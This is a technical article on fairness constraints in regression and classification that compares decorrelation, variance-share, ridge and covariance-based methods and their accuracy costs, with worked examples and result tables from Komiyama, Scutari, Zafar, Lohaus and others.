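*A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) finds a similar square-root law without assuming Gaussian data. Its predictor may use s as well as x. It measures unfairness by how far each group's distribution of predictions lies from a common average distribution, using the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest mean squared shift that turns one distribution into another. If the designer allows a fraction r of the original unfairness,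 the best predictor is √r times the unconstrained predictor plus (1 − √r) times the fully fair one. The added squared error is (1 − √r)² times the amount added by full demographic parity.

Halving the unfairness therefore loses about 8.6% as much accuracy as full parity does. Cutting it to 1% of its original level loses 81% as much, so removing the last 1% accounts for the other 19%. The result requires only that predictions within each group have finite variance and that no single value has positive probability, so accuracy also falls steeply near zero unfairness when the data are not Gaussian. In the two-vector problem with θ = 45°, halving the squared correlation loses 13.4% as much accuracy as eliminating it. With θ = 80°, the figure is 8.8%. The two laws converge as θ approaches 90°.

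The rise looks less steep when the retained share is plotted against the correlation √ε, because it is then nearly a straight line from zero tolerance. The advantage over chance in guessing a yes-or-no attribute from the score is also roughly proportional to the correlation. For two equal groups with normally distributed scores, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0 reduces the best guesser's accuracy from 54% to 50%. In the example, the same change removes a fifth of the unconstrained score's R². A small positive tolerance seems the better default unless a designer has a specific reason to require zero.

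### What the cost depends on

At ε = 0 the retained share of R² depends only on θ, so removing a faint trace of the attribute lowers R² by the same proportion as removing a strong one. If ‖b_s‖ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, with θ still 45°, the unconstrained score would have a squared correlation of only 0.005 with s, yet exact decorrelation would still halve its R². A tolerance of 0.01 would leave R² unchanged, because the unconstrained score would already satisfy it.

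The loss in accuracy also depends heavily on whether the model may use s when it makes a prediction. Without s, the designer has to discard everything along b_s, including useful differences between people in the same group, whereas with s the designer can subtract just the part of each input that s predicts.

The formula also covers a model that takes s as an input along with x. The best prediction of s is then s itself, so ‖b_s‖ becomes 1. If s adds nothing to the prediction of y once x is known, cos²θ in the example becomes 0.125, the squared correlation between the unconstrained score and s. Exact decorrelation then leaves an R² of 0.64 × 0.875 = 0.56, compared with 0.32 when the model cannot use s.

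*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* analyses this kind of subtraction. It regresses the inputs on the attribute, keeps the residuals and calculates the loss in R², which grows as the groups' input distributions move apart. The calculation uses the true attribute, but the method uses an estimate. If that estimate is the best linear prediction of s from the same inputs, subtracting the part of the inputs it predicts removes the whole direction b_s, and the R² in the example falls back to 0.32.

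When y and s each depend on several directions, the designer can also choose how many shared directions to keep. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) builds a representation from the target directions that are uncorrelated with s, then adds back m shared components. The representation is uncorrelated with s at m = 0 and keeps everything relevant to y at the largest m. Because m must be a whole number, whereas ε can take any value, a designer with one shared component can only keep it or drop it.

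### What the solution assumes

The geometry uses only correlations, so for any distribution with finite variances, the corner solution gives the linear score with the highest squared correlation with y among those that meet the limit on s. If the data are Gaussian, it also follows that no nonlinear score would do better and that a small correlation with s means little information about s, but both claims can fail on real data.

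The closed form also covers only one attribute. Two attributes with separate limits give two slabs, and the solution depends on which of their edges bind. At zero tolerance, the retained share is still the squared sine of an angle, now between b_y and the span of the attribute vectors. Adding an attribute therefore never increases the retained share, and leaves it unchanged if the new vector already lies in that span.

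Shah and colleagues' program also treats b_y and b_s as known. If b_s is estimated, a score that meets the limit under the estimate can still exceed it in the population.

The accuracy measure is squared error, but a lender who approves everyone above a cutoff cares about mistakes near that cutoff. A fall in R² from 0.64 to 0.445 does not determine how many of the lender's decisions change. The fairness criterion is demographic parity, so when the groups differ in the true target, some of the lost R² reflects that difference.

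## Limiting the share of a prediction's variance that the attribute explains

The solution above covers one attribute and a score whose scale does not matter. But a regression model has to predict a salary or a grade in the original units, and the law may protect several attributes at once, including numeric ones such as age. Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues (2018) handle this case in *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints* by limiting the share of the prediction's variance that the protected attributes explain.

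### Splitting the features

Their method first removes from each feature whatever s predicts linearly. With all variables centred, a least-squares regression of x on s gives a matrix of slopes B, and the **residuals** are

u = x − Bᵀs

Least-squares residuals have zero covariance with the variables in the regression, so every linear function of u has zero covariance with s in the data used for the fit. In new data, a correlation of order 1/√n remains. For a yes-or-no attribute, taking the residuals means subtracting each group's average. In the four-résumé example, this puts Ana and Carl at (0.5, −1) and Bea and Dan at (−0.5, 1).

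Komiyama and Shimao (2017), in *Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning*, adapted this step from two-stage least squares, which economists use to remove bias from regressions. They proved that u becomes independent of s in large samples if x is a linear function of s plus noise that is independent of s. Any model trained on u then satisfies demographic parity. If the noise depends on s, the method guarantees only that the predictions of linear models have zero covariance with s. In the earlier example of women at 3 and −3 and men at 2 and −2, the covariance is zero, but squaring the numbers reveals everyone's sex.

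Komiyama and Shimao also let the designer exempt features that justify a difference in predictions. In Adult, a dataset of American census records, women earn less than men on average but also work fewer hours, so predicting equal average incomes would mean predicting lower hourly pay for men. The designer can avoid this by leaving hours worked unadjusted.

Komiyama and colleagues then predict the target from both parts:

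ŷ = sᵀα + uᵀβ

Setting α to zero gives a fully decorrelated prediction. Leaving α free gives ordinary regression, because s and u together contain the same information as s and x. Since s and u are uncorrelated, the variance of ŷ is αᵀV_sα + βᵀV_uβ, where V_s and V_u are their covariance matrices. The constraint limits the first term's share of this total to ε. Multiplying out the fraction gives

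(1 − ε)αᵀV_sα − εβᵀV_uβ ≤ 0

With one attribute, the share equals the squared correlation between ŷ and s, so ε means the same as in the Gaussian problem. With several attributes, it is the R² from regressing ŷ on all of them together. The R² does not count the overlap between attributes such as "over 65" and "retired" twice, because V_s accounts for their correlation. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) describe the criterion as a more limited form of independence, because it constrains only a few averages.

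### Why the allowed set is not convex

A plain limit αᵀV_sα ≤ ε would be convex, like the slab described earlier. The share limit subtracts a term in β, so a model may rely more on s if it also relies more on u.

With one attribute and one residual, each with variance 1, and ε = 0.1, the constraint becomes 0.9α² ≤ 0.1β², or |α| ≤ |β|/3. The pairs (α, β) = (1, 3) and (1, −3) both satisfy it. Their midpoint, (1, 0), violates it, because that model predicts from s alone, so the attribute explains 100% of the prediction's variance.

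The allowed pairs form two wedges that meet at the origin. One could find the best model in each wedge and keep the better of the two. But with two or more residuals, the wedges join to form the region outside a cone, which is not a union of finitely many convex sets. Standard convex solvers do not apply, and a gradient method may stop at a local optimum that is not the best solution overall.

### Two exact methods

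Apart from a constant, the squared error is

f = αᵀV_sα + βᵀV_uβ − 2(q_sᵀα + q_uᵀβ)

where q_s and q_u are the covariances of s and u with y. Call the left side of the fairness constraint g.

Komiyama and colleagues first use the **Lagrangian dual**. For any multiplier ξ ≥ 0, the minimum of f + ξg over all models is at most the lowest error of any allowed model, because allowed models have g ≤ 0. The dual problem is to find the ξ that gives the highest such lower bound. Here that bound equals the true optimum, although it often falls short in nonconvex problems. A theorem by Sturm and Zhang rules out a gap when there is a single quadratic constraint and some model satisfies it strictly.

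The dual leads to a semidefinite program (SDP). If v is the vector (1, α, β), then f and g are linear in the entries of the matrix A = vvᵀ. The SDP optimizes over every matrix A that has no negative eigenvalues and a 1 in the top-left corner, without requiring A to have rank one. This gives the correct optimal error. If A has rank one, the designer can read α and β from it. Otherwise, its leading eigenvector gives only an approximate model, which may violate the constraint. The usual interior-point solvers tend to return matrices of higher rank, so a designer may learn the best possible error without getting a model that achieves it.

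The other method produces the model directly. It adds a variable γ, requires f ≤ γ and minimizes γ. Because g ≤ 0, every allowed model also satisfies f + g/ε ≤ γ. In that sum the two terms in βᵀV_uβ cancel, which leaves

(1/ε)αᵀV_sα − 2(q_sᵀα + q_uᵀβ) ≤ γ

This inequality is convex. Replacing g ≤ 0 with it enlarges the allowed region to the convex hull of the original, the smallest convex set that contains it. Minimizing γ over the hull gives the same optimum as before, and the new problem is a convex QCQP that ordinary software can solve. The method divides by ε, so it needs ε > 0. When ε = 0, one sets α to zero and regresses y on u.

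Both methods took about the same time in preliminary tests, so Komiyama and colleagues used the QCQP. The size of the solver's matrices depends on the number of features, not the number of people, which keeps large datasets manageable.

### A simpler route to the same solution

Komiyama and colleagues call the multiplier ξ "not very useful" by itself, but in the linear problem it determines the whole model. Setting the derivatives of f + ξg to zero gives

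α = α₀/(1 + ξ(1 − ε)) and β = β₀/(1 − ξε)

where α₀ and β₀ are the ordinary least-squares coefficients. The constraint shrinks all the coefficients on s by one factor and enlarges all the coefficients on u by another. As long as u carries some information about y, a search over the single number ξ solves the problem.

The accuracy also has a closed form. Let R²_s and R²_u be the shares of the variance in y that s and u explain on their own. When the constraint binds, the best model reaches

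R² = (√(ε·R²_s) + √((1 − ε)·R²_u))²

This is the retained-share formula from the Gaussian problem for a model that may use s. It holds for any number of attributes. Suppose s explains 20% of the variance in y and u explains 40%. With ordinary regression, R² is 0.60 and s accounts for a third of the prediction's variance. A tolerance of 0.05 lowers R² to 0.513, and a tolerance of zero lowers it to 0.40.

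At ε = 0.05, the coefficients on s shrink to 36% of their original size, while those on u grow by 10%. The model meets the limit partly by exaggerating differences between people that are unrelated to s. This is a drawback of limiting a share if the designer wants a smaller gap between groups, because increasing the prediction's total variance lowers the share without narrowing the gap.

### Nonlinear effects and the four tests

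The share of variance that a linear model explains can miss unfairness that depends nonlinearly on a numeric attribute. If a lender favours middle-aged applicants over the young and the old, the correlation between age and the prediction may be zero. Komiyama and colleagues therefore add a **kernel** version, which replaces s and the features with many nonlinear functions of them and applies the same linear method. An exact kernel would require matrices with a row and a column for every person, so they approximate it with random Fourier features, a fixed number of randomly chosen waves, ten times as many as the original variables. They transform x before regressing it on the transformed s, so that the residuals are also uncorrelated with the nonlinear functions of s.

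They tested the method on four datasets, using three-fifths of the data for training, one-fifth to choose settings and one-fifth to measure error.

| Dataset | Size | Target | Attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 communities | Violent crime rate | Shares of African American and foreign-born residents |
| COMPAS | 5,855 offenders in Florida | Reoffending within two years | Gender, race |
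| NLSY | 7,244 people in a labour survey | Income in 1990 | Gender, age |
| LSAC | 20,798 law students | Grade average | Race, age |

On all four datasets, a stricter tolerance increased the prediction error. The kernel versions clearly beat the linear one on COMPAS and LSAC but did no better on the other two. To find the source of the gain, Komiyama and colleagues also ran a version that transformed the features but not s. It matched the full kernel version on every dataset except LSAC, where the full version could use the nonlinear relation between age and grades.

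In the NLSY data, gender predicted income better than age did, so gender accounted for most of the variance that the two attributes were allowed to explain. A joint limit permits this because it restricts only their combined share.

### The ridge-penalty alternative

Scutari and colleagues keep the same residuals and the same share but replace the optimization with a ridge penalty, which adds λ‖α‖² to the squared error. The penalty shrinks only the coefficients on s. Those on u stay at their least-squares values for every tolerance, so βᵀV_uβ is a constant and the constraint becomes

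αᵀV_sα ≤ (ε/(1 − ε))·βᵀV_uβ

If ordinary regression already satisfies this, λ is zero. Otherwise the left side falls steadily as λ grows, and a one-variable search finds the λ at which the two sides are equal. The method extends to logistic regression and survival models, where it limits the share of the deviance (a generalization of squared error) that s explains.

Scutari and colleagues prefer this partly because the coefficients are easier to interpret. In their simulated example, Komiyama's coefficients on u rose with ε, levelled off near ε = 0.3, then fell until the constraint stopped binding at 0.85. The formula for β accounts for this behaviour, which they call difficult to explain. It gives ordinary least-squares values at both ends and a peak at ε = (1 − √(1 − 0.85))/2 = 0.31.

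The ridge method is only slightly less accurate than the exact solution. In the example with R²_s = 0.2 and R²_u = 0.4, it reaches an R² of 0.509 at ε = 0.05, while the exact solution reaches 0.513.

Scutari and colleagues also found a flaw in the 2018 experiments. The theory requires computing the residuals with ordinary least squares, but Komiyama and colleagues used regularized regression, which shrinks the slopes B and so leaves part of s in u. For one centred attribute whose squared values sum to 1,000, a penalty of 100 leaves 100/1,100, or 9%, of the original covariance between the attribute and a feature. In a simulation with three features and three attributes, Scutari and colleagues calculated the share with and without the missing covariance term in its denominator. The two results differed by 3% to 5% of their value at tolerances of 0.01 and 0.02, and by up to 16% at 0.10.

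I think this understates the problem, because the comparison leaves the numerator unchanged. If u still contains some of s, then uᵀβ also carries s into the prediction. Even a model with α = 0, whose nominal share is zero, would correlate with the attribute.

### How the methods compare

Scutari and colleagues compared linear models on the four datasets above and on German Credit, which has 1,000 loans. They used 50 runs of ten-fold cross-validation at seven tolerances from 0 to 0.5. The ridge method and Komiyama's are identical at zero tolerance. At every positive tolerance, the ridge method predicted better, although the difference was negligible on German Credit and Communities and Crime.

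The ridge method also had lower error on the training data, for every positive tolerance on NLSY, LSAC and German Credit. That should be impossible, since an exact optimum cannot have higher error than another model that satisfies the same constraint on the same data. Scutari and colleagues attribute this result mainly to nearly redundant attributes. On four of the five datasets, V_s had an eigenvalue below 0.000001, which can make the QCQP numerically unstable. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the solver than against the share constraint. The one-variable search over ξ should avoid the problem, since it needs only the fitted values sᵀα₀, which are well defined even when attributes are redundant.

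A third competitor, a linear version of a model by Zafar and colleagues, limits the covariance of the prediction with each attribute and predicts from x alone. At zero tolerance it gave everyone the same prediction. The constraint applies to the weighted sum of the features, so Scutari and colleagues cannot be right when they explain this result by saying that the model can keep only features that are uncorrelated with every attribute. With 101 features and two attributes, zero covariance imposes two linear equations on 101 weights, which leaves at least 99 dimensions of possible weights. A model without s does lose more accuracy than one with s, as the Gaussian example showed, but losing all of it suggests a fault in the fitting.

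For yes-or-no targets, Scutari and colleagues used COMPAS, Adult (30,162 people) and records of 41,188 marketing calls by a Portuguese bank. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. The ridge method scored 0.689 to 0.703 on COMPAS and 0.614 to 0.649 on Adult, depending on the tolerance. The method from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* scored 0.679 on COMPAS and 0.581 on Adult, but Scutari and colleagues ran it with default settings and only one tolerance.

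### Using the attribute at prediction time

Both share-limited methods require s for every new person, even at zero tolerance, because computing u means subtracting what s predicts. In the four-résumé example, a woman and a man who both had the representation (0, 0) would get the residuals (−1.5, −2) and (1.5, 2), and so would generally get different predictions. Matloff and Zhang (2022), in *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML*, warn that this may be illegal in some jurisdictions. Scutari (2023), in *fairml*, which describes software for these models, suggests using the covariance-limited model when collecting s for new cases is a problem.

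Matloff and Zhang also tested the ridge method on census records of 20,090 programmers and engineers in Silicon Valley, with income as the target and gender as the attribute. Tightening the tolerance from 0.35 to 0.05 hardly changed their measure of unfairness, a squared correlation that stayed between 0.214 and 0.220. This does not mean the constraint failed, because they correlated the prediction with the estimated probability that a person is female given the other features, and not with gender itself. A prediction can be uncorrelated with gender and still follow that probability, for example by giving higher incomes to people in mostly male occupations within each gender. The share constraint allows this. The test shows that residualized predictions still use occupation.

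The share is also only an estimate. In the cross-validation tests, the share on held-out data matched the required level, but Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, argue that a single figure doesn't show the risk of an unfair model. They propose resampling the data many times and splitting each sample into training and validation parts. The designer refits the model on resamples of the training part and measures the share on the validation part to see how often it exceeds ε. Panero, Wit and Scutari also suggest penalizing models that are too unfair much more heavily than models that are fairer than required.

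### When nobody recorded the attribute

Lin and Booth, in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, apply the same quadratic constraint when the data do not include s. They assume that the distributions of some features differ between hidden groups, and they fit a mixture model by alternating between estimating each person's probability of belonging to each group and re-estimating the groups' distributions. The estimated probabilities replace s in both the residuals and the constraint.

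The mixture model identifies groups accurately only when they are far apart. With two equally large groups and one normally distributed feature, guessing the group correctly 95% of the time requires the group means to be 3.3 standard deviations apart, even if the distributions are known. The model is also fitted without group labels, so the groups it finds may have little to do with sex or race.

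The loss in R² that Lin and Booth calculate for the true s has a simple form when there is only one feature. Suppose x has mean μ in one group, which makes up a share p of the population, and mean 0 in the other, with variance σ² within each. Let y equal x times a slope b, plus noise with variance τ². Then

R² before = b²(p(1 − p)μ² + σ²) / (b²p(1 − p)μ² + b²σ² + τ²)

R² after = b²σ² / (b²p(1 − p)μ² + b²σ² + τ²)

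The two differ by p(1 − p)μ², the variance in x that comes from the gap between the groups. With p = 0.5, μ = 2, a slope of 1 and both variances equal to 1, this term is 0.25 × 4 = 1. Residualizing lowers R² from 2/3 to 1/3, because half of the variance that x explained came from the difference between the groups. Allowing s to explain 1% of the prediction's variance would raise R² from 0.33 to 0.40, by the closed form above.

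Their tests on real data have yes-or-no targets, so they instead use logistic regression with a penalty on the covariance between the predicted probabilities and the inferred groups. The results therefore do not test the quadratic constraint itself. The table compares this method with an unconstrained model and with one that used the true attribute, which is gender for Adult and race for COMPAS. The equalized-odds gap is the largest difference between groups in true-positive or false-positive rates.

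| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Parity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | Unconstrained | 0.856 | 0.046 | 0.089 |
| Adult | True attribute | 0.845 | 0.040 | 0.058 |
| Adult | Inferred attribute | 0.837 | 0.025 | 0.058 |
| COMPAS | Unconstrained | 0.681 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| COMPAS | True attribute | 0.674 | 0.154 | 0.122 |
| COMPAS | Inferred attribute | 0.678 | 0.130 | 0.132 |

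The method lowers accuracy by about two percentage points on Adult and by almost nothing on COMPAS. The parity column is less reliable because, for their own method, Lin and Booth report a distance between the inferred groups instead of the parity gap. The inferred attribute had an AUROC of 0.70 on Adult and 0.62 on COMPAS, so the inferred groups match the real ones only loosely.

The third dataset, Arrhythmia, has 452 heart patients and 279 features, and a variable-selection step kept six of those features. A stronger penalty again reduced the group distance and increased the error. But the AUROC for gender was only 0.57, not much better than guessing, so the smaller distance is weak evidence that the model treats women and men more alike.

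## Whether a small covariance makes a classifier's decisions fair

A classifier's score has to be turned into a decision, as when a bank approves a loan only if the score is above a cutoff. Decorrelation constraints usually limit the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the scores rather than the decisions, because scores are much easier to optimize. Approval rates may therefore still differ between groups.

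### The decision boundary covariance

A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = wᵀx + b and accepts a person when the score is positive. The points with a score of zero form its decision boundary. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, proposed limiting the covariance between the attribute and the signed distance to this boundary, which is positive on the accepting side and negative on the other:

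|(1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) f(xᵢ)| ≤ √ε

Here s̄ is the average of s over the n people in the training data. Squaring both sides gives the usual quadratic constraint.

Limiting the acceptance rates directly is hard because a rate changes only when someone crosses the boundary. A small change in the weights usually moves nobody across, so a gradient method has no direction to follow. The covariance is linear in w, so bounding it restricts the weights to a slab and keeps logistic regression convex. A support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, also remains convex. The method requires s only during training.

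Like any covariance limit, the formula depends on the scale of the raw score, so halving w and b halves the covariance without changing any decision. The logistic loss discourages this shrinking because it is lower when correct scores are more confident, but a positive tolerance still doesn't correspond to a fixed gap in acceptance rates.

### Two formulations and their results

Zafar and colleagues' first formulation minimizes the classifier's loss subject to the covariance limit. Their second minimizes the covariance subject to a limit on the loss:

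minimize |cov(f(x), s)| subject to L(w) ≤ (1 + γ)L(w*)

Here w* is the unconstrained solution, and γ = 0.05 allows the training loss to rise by 5%. The motivation is the "business necessity" clause in American discrimination law, under which an employer may insist on a level of performance but should cause as little disparity as possible at that level. In the journal version, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) suggest γ = 0 for maximum fairness at no loss in accuracy. That helps only if several models tie for the lowest loss. Logistic regression usually has a single best model, so γ = 0 returns w*.

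They first tested the covariance limit on 4,000 artificial people with two features, at two strengths of association between the attribute and the label.

| Association | Covariance limit | Accuracy | Acceptance rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker | None | 0.87 | 33% and 74% |
| Weaker | Loose | 0.82 | 44% and 62% |
| Weaker | Tight | 0.74 | 50% and 51% |
| Stronger | None | 0.87 | 21% and 87% |
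| Stronger | Loose | 0.71 | 38% and 62% |
| Stronger | Tight | 0.60 | 47% and 46% |

The tight limit nearly equalized the rates but greatly reduced accuracy. An SVM with a curved boundary did less well on a second artificial dataset. With the covariance limit at zero and the stronger association, it still accepted 45% of one group and 37% of the other, and its accuracy was only 0.56.

On the Adult census data, ordinary logistic regression predicted a high income for 8% of women and 26% of men, with an accuracy of 0.846. On marketing data from a Portuguese bank, it predicted that 6% of clients aged 25 to 60 and 25% of younger and older clients would subscribe to a deposit. In both cases, the gap shrank on training and held-out data as the limit on covariance tightened.

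The gap closed differently on the two datasets. On Adult, the constrained model moved some women into the high-income class and some men out of it. On the bank data, it only removed younger and older clients from the list of likely subscribers, which doesn't help a bank find customers. The second formulation can prevent this by limiting the loss for each person separately, so that nobody in the favoured group whom the original model accepted is rejected. It then closes the gap by accepting more people from both groups. Zafar and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy further for the same gap.

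### Equal averages with unequal acceptance rates

Suppose half of group A scores +1 and the other half scores −1, while 90% of group B scores +1 and 10% scores −9. Both groups average zero, so the covariance between score and group is zero. With a cutoff at zero, the classifier accepts 50% of group A and 90% of group B.

Adding the same number to every score changes who is accepted but not the covariance, because the deviations sᵢ − s̄ add up to zero.

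| Added to every score | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 0 |
| +2 | 100% | 90% | 0 |

The constraint therefore cannot distinguish a classifier that favours B from one that favours A, or from one that rejects everybody.

Capping the scores, say to between −1 and 1, doesn't solve the problem. If 99% of one group score 0.01 and the rest score −0.99, and the other group has the same scores with the signs reversed, both groups average zero but their acceptance rates are 99% and 1%.

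The constraint can also rule out a classifier that satisfies parity. If half of each group scores −1, and the other half scores +1 in one group and +9 in the other, both acceptance rates are 50%, but the average scores are 0 and 4, so the covariance is not zero. This contradicts Zafar and colleagues, who state that equal acceptance rates imply a covariance near zero in large samples, though not the reverse.

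These examples are extreme. The constraint works well when the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, because equal averages then make the distributions identical and the acceptance rates match at every cutoff. If the distributions differ only in spread, whether the rates match depends on the cutoff. For example, if both groups' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 but have standard deviations of 1 and 2, a cutoff at 0 accepts half of each group, while a cutoff at 1 accepts 16% of the first and 31% of the second.

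A small remaining correlation also matters more when few people are accepted. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and the squared correlation between score and group is 0.01. A cutoff halfway between the two average scores accepts 54% of one group and 46% of the other, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. Raising the cutoff by one standard deviation lowers these rates to 18.4% and 13.6%. The lower rate is then 74% of the higher one, so the same model fails the rule.

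### How often this happens with real data

In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) tested whether this weakness matters in practice. They start from the identity relating the acceptance gap to the covariance of the decision with s. Zafar and colleagues' constraint replaces the yes-or-no decision in that identity with the score, which is called a linear relaxation.

They trained classifiers on six datasets with the relaxed limit set to zero, and repeated each experiment ten times. Some classifiers had linear boundaries, and others used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows curved ones. The table shows some of the results on test data. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the classifiers used 38 labels, such as "eyeglasses", to predict whether the person was smiling. The attribute was sex in the first three datasets, and in Communities and Crime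 it was whether a community's share of white residents was above average.

| Dataset | Boundary | Gap in average scores, before and after | Gap in acceptance rates, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | Linear | 0.51 → 0.02 | 25 → 21 points |
| CelebA | Curved | 0.46 → 0.02 | 20 → 17 points |
| Adult | Curved | 0.52 → 0.02 | 21 → 20 points |
| Dutch census | Linear | 0.59 → 0.03 | 17 → 3 points |
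| Dutch census | Curved | 0.50 → 0.07 | 16 → 13 points |
| Communities and Crime | Curved | 2.64 → 0.22 | 67 → 45 points |

On CelebA and on Adult with a curved boundary, the constraint almost eliminated the gap in average scores but barely changed the decisions. On the Dutch data with a linear boundary, it made the decisions fairer.

Lohaus and colleagues attribute the difference between linear and curved boundaries to flexibility. A flexible model can shift a group's average score by greatly changing the scores of a few selected people, while leaving nearly all decisions the same. In the example above, the 10% of group B who score −9 shift the average this way. In a test on 1,000 people from Adult, changing the fairness limit had no visible effect on the acceptance gap unless training strongly penalized complex boundaries (regularization).

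The constraint also failed on CelebA with a linear boundary, so flexibility cannot be the whole explanation. Lohaus and colleagues' fairer method reduced the acceptance gap there to 2 points but left a gap of 0.42 in average scores, so a covariance limit near zero would have excluded that model.

An acceptance gap of zero can also be misleading. With a linear boundary on the Adult census dataset, the constraint reduced the gap from 25 points to zero because the classifier predicted a low income for practically everyone. The competing fairness methods had the same result. Lohaus and colleagues had removed several features, including capital gains, which may be why Zafar and colleagues obtained more useful models from the same dataset.

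### Constraining the decision itself

For a yes-or-no attribute, the mismatch disappears if the constraint applies to the decision ŷ instead of the score, because zero covariance is then equivalent to demographic parity. With a positive tolerance,

|cov(ŷ, s)| ≤ √ε implies an acceptance gap of at most √ε/(p(1 − p))

where p is again the share of people with s = 1. To keep the gap below 5 points with two equal groups, ε must be about 0.00016.

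Researchers usually optimize a smooth substitute for ŷ because ŷ jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff and is flat everywhere else, as Wang, Wang and Liu (2022) explain in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*. Closer substitutes than the linear one have their own problems. Zafar and colleagues also used min(0, f(x)), which ignores how far above the cutoff a person scores, but this makes the problem non-convex, so the solver may miss the best model. Wu and colleagues enclose the true gap between a convex upper bound and a concave lower bound. On Lohaus and colleagues' toy data, however, no classifier satisfied both bounds for any symmetric target up to 1.13, even though an acceptance gap can never exceed 1.

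Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, keeps a convex substitute but uses the real gap to decide how strongly to apply it. It minimizes

loss + λ × (substitute for the gap) + regularization

and measures the acceptance gap of the resulting classifier. If one value of λ favours men and another favours women, the method tries the midpoint, keeps the half of the interval in which the sign changes, and repeats. Lohaus and colleagues prove that the gap varies continuously with λ under fairly mild conditions, so some value in between gives a gap of exactly zero. Ten rounds narrow the interval by a factor of about 1,000.

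SearchFair reduced the gap on CelebA to 1 or 2 points, but the error rose from 16% to 19% with a linear boundary and from 15% to 17% with a curved one. The theorem does not guarantee accuracy. On Communities and Crime with a curved boundary, SearchFair reached a gap of 2 points with an error of 32%, compared with 34% for giving every community the same label.

One can also adjust a trained model's decisions without changing the model. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021) learn a separate cutoff for each group and randomize the decisions for people close to it. Randomizing matters when many people have almost the same score, because a sharp cutoff would accept or reject all of them together. For logistic regression on Adult, the method cut the gap from 0.39 to 0.01 and lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 83.0%. The method needs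 s for every new applicant, and two people in the same group with the same score can receive different decisions.

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic also prove a limit on the gap in the wider population, but it is loose for samples of ordinary size. With two groups, 10,000 people and 95% confidence, the limit is 39 points above the target. Reducing that excess to below 5 points requires about a million people. The gaps of 1 or 2 points measured on test data are much better evidence that the method works.

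### Penalizing predicted probabilities

Current training software often penalizes the model's predicted probability h(x), which lies between the raw score and the decision. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2024), in *FAIRRET*, provide such penalties for PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. For demographic parity, their basic measure compares a group's average probability with the overall average. Writing s = 1 for members of the group, it is

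|E[s·h(x)] / (E[s]·E[h(x)]) − 1| = |cov(h(x), s)| / (E[s]·E[h(x)])

This is a covariance penalty divided by two averages. The division prevents the model from reducing the penalty by shrinking every probability in proportion.

Buyl and colleagues define their decisions as random draws, so a person with h(x) = 0.4 has a 40% chance of acceptance. Equal average probabilities therefore give equal expected acceptance rates. Most lenders and employers use a cutoff instead, and equal averages then no longer guarantee equal acceptance rates. If every woman has a probability of 0.4, while half the men have 0.7 and half have 0.1, both groups average 0.4, but a cutoff at 0.5 accepts no women and half the men. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties only approximate fairness for these hard decisions. A steeper function of the score comes closer to a cutoff but provides less gradient to learn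 from.

### Tuning until the measured gap closes

A designer can also keep the simple covariance constraint and use the acceptance gap on held-out data to choose its settings. In their main experiments, Lohaus and colleagues chose the regularization and kernel width for accuracy alone, which favours flexible models and so puts the covariance constraint at a disadvantage.

They reran the tests with two other selection rules. One took the fairest model among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy. The other took the most accurate model among those with a gap below 5 points. Under both rules, the covariance-constrained models became about as fair as SearchFair on most datasets, but still not on CelebA with a linear boundary.

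Lohaus and colleagues object that such tuning makes it unclear whether the constraint or the regularization produced the fairness. This uncertainty matters for a theory of the constraint, but much less for a lender who needs one acceptable model and can check its decisions. The failure on CelebA is the more serious objection, because none of the available settings closed the gap there.

Tuning also requires enough data. With 1,000 people in each group and acceptance rates near 50%, the measured gap between the groups' rates has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. If a designer tries dozens of settings and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap will be partly due to chance, so the final check requires data not used to choose the setting. Any later change to the cutoff requires a new check.

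### Comparisons with other methods

Zafar and colleagues compared their constraint with three alternatives on the Adult and bank data. The constraint performed about as well as a penalty on the mutual information between the decision and the sensitive attribute s, slightly better on Adult and slightly worse on the bank data. A method that alters the training data before fitting did worst. Separate cutoffs for each group gave the best combination of accuracy and parity, but they require s at decision time.

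When the constrained model could also use s, most of that advantage disappeared. On Adult, it reached an accuracy of 0.839 with a 9-point gap, while separate cutoffs tuned to a similar gap reached 0.840 with a 7-point gap. Separate cutoffs could also reduce the gap to 1 point, at an accuracy of 0.828.

A version of the constraint for equalized odds also did well. It limits the covariance between s and min(0, y·f(x)), where y is +1 or −1. The minimum is zero for everyone the model classifies correctly, so only mistakes contribute to the covariance. Zafar and colleagues tested this version on 5,287 defendants from COMPAS and 5,832 police stops in New York. Race was the sensitive attribute, and it was available to both fairness methods. The table shows the results when each method tried to equalize both error rates.

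| Data | Method | Accuracy | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | Unconstrained | 0.664 | 18 points | 29 points |
| COMPAS | Covariance limit | 0.654 | 2 points | 3 points |
| COMPAS | Separate cutoffs (Hardt and colleagues) | 0.632 | 2 points | 1 point |
| Police stops | Unconstrained | 0.751 | 27 points | 12 points |
| Police stops | Covariance limit | 0.726 | 7 points | 7 points |
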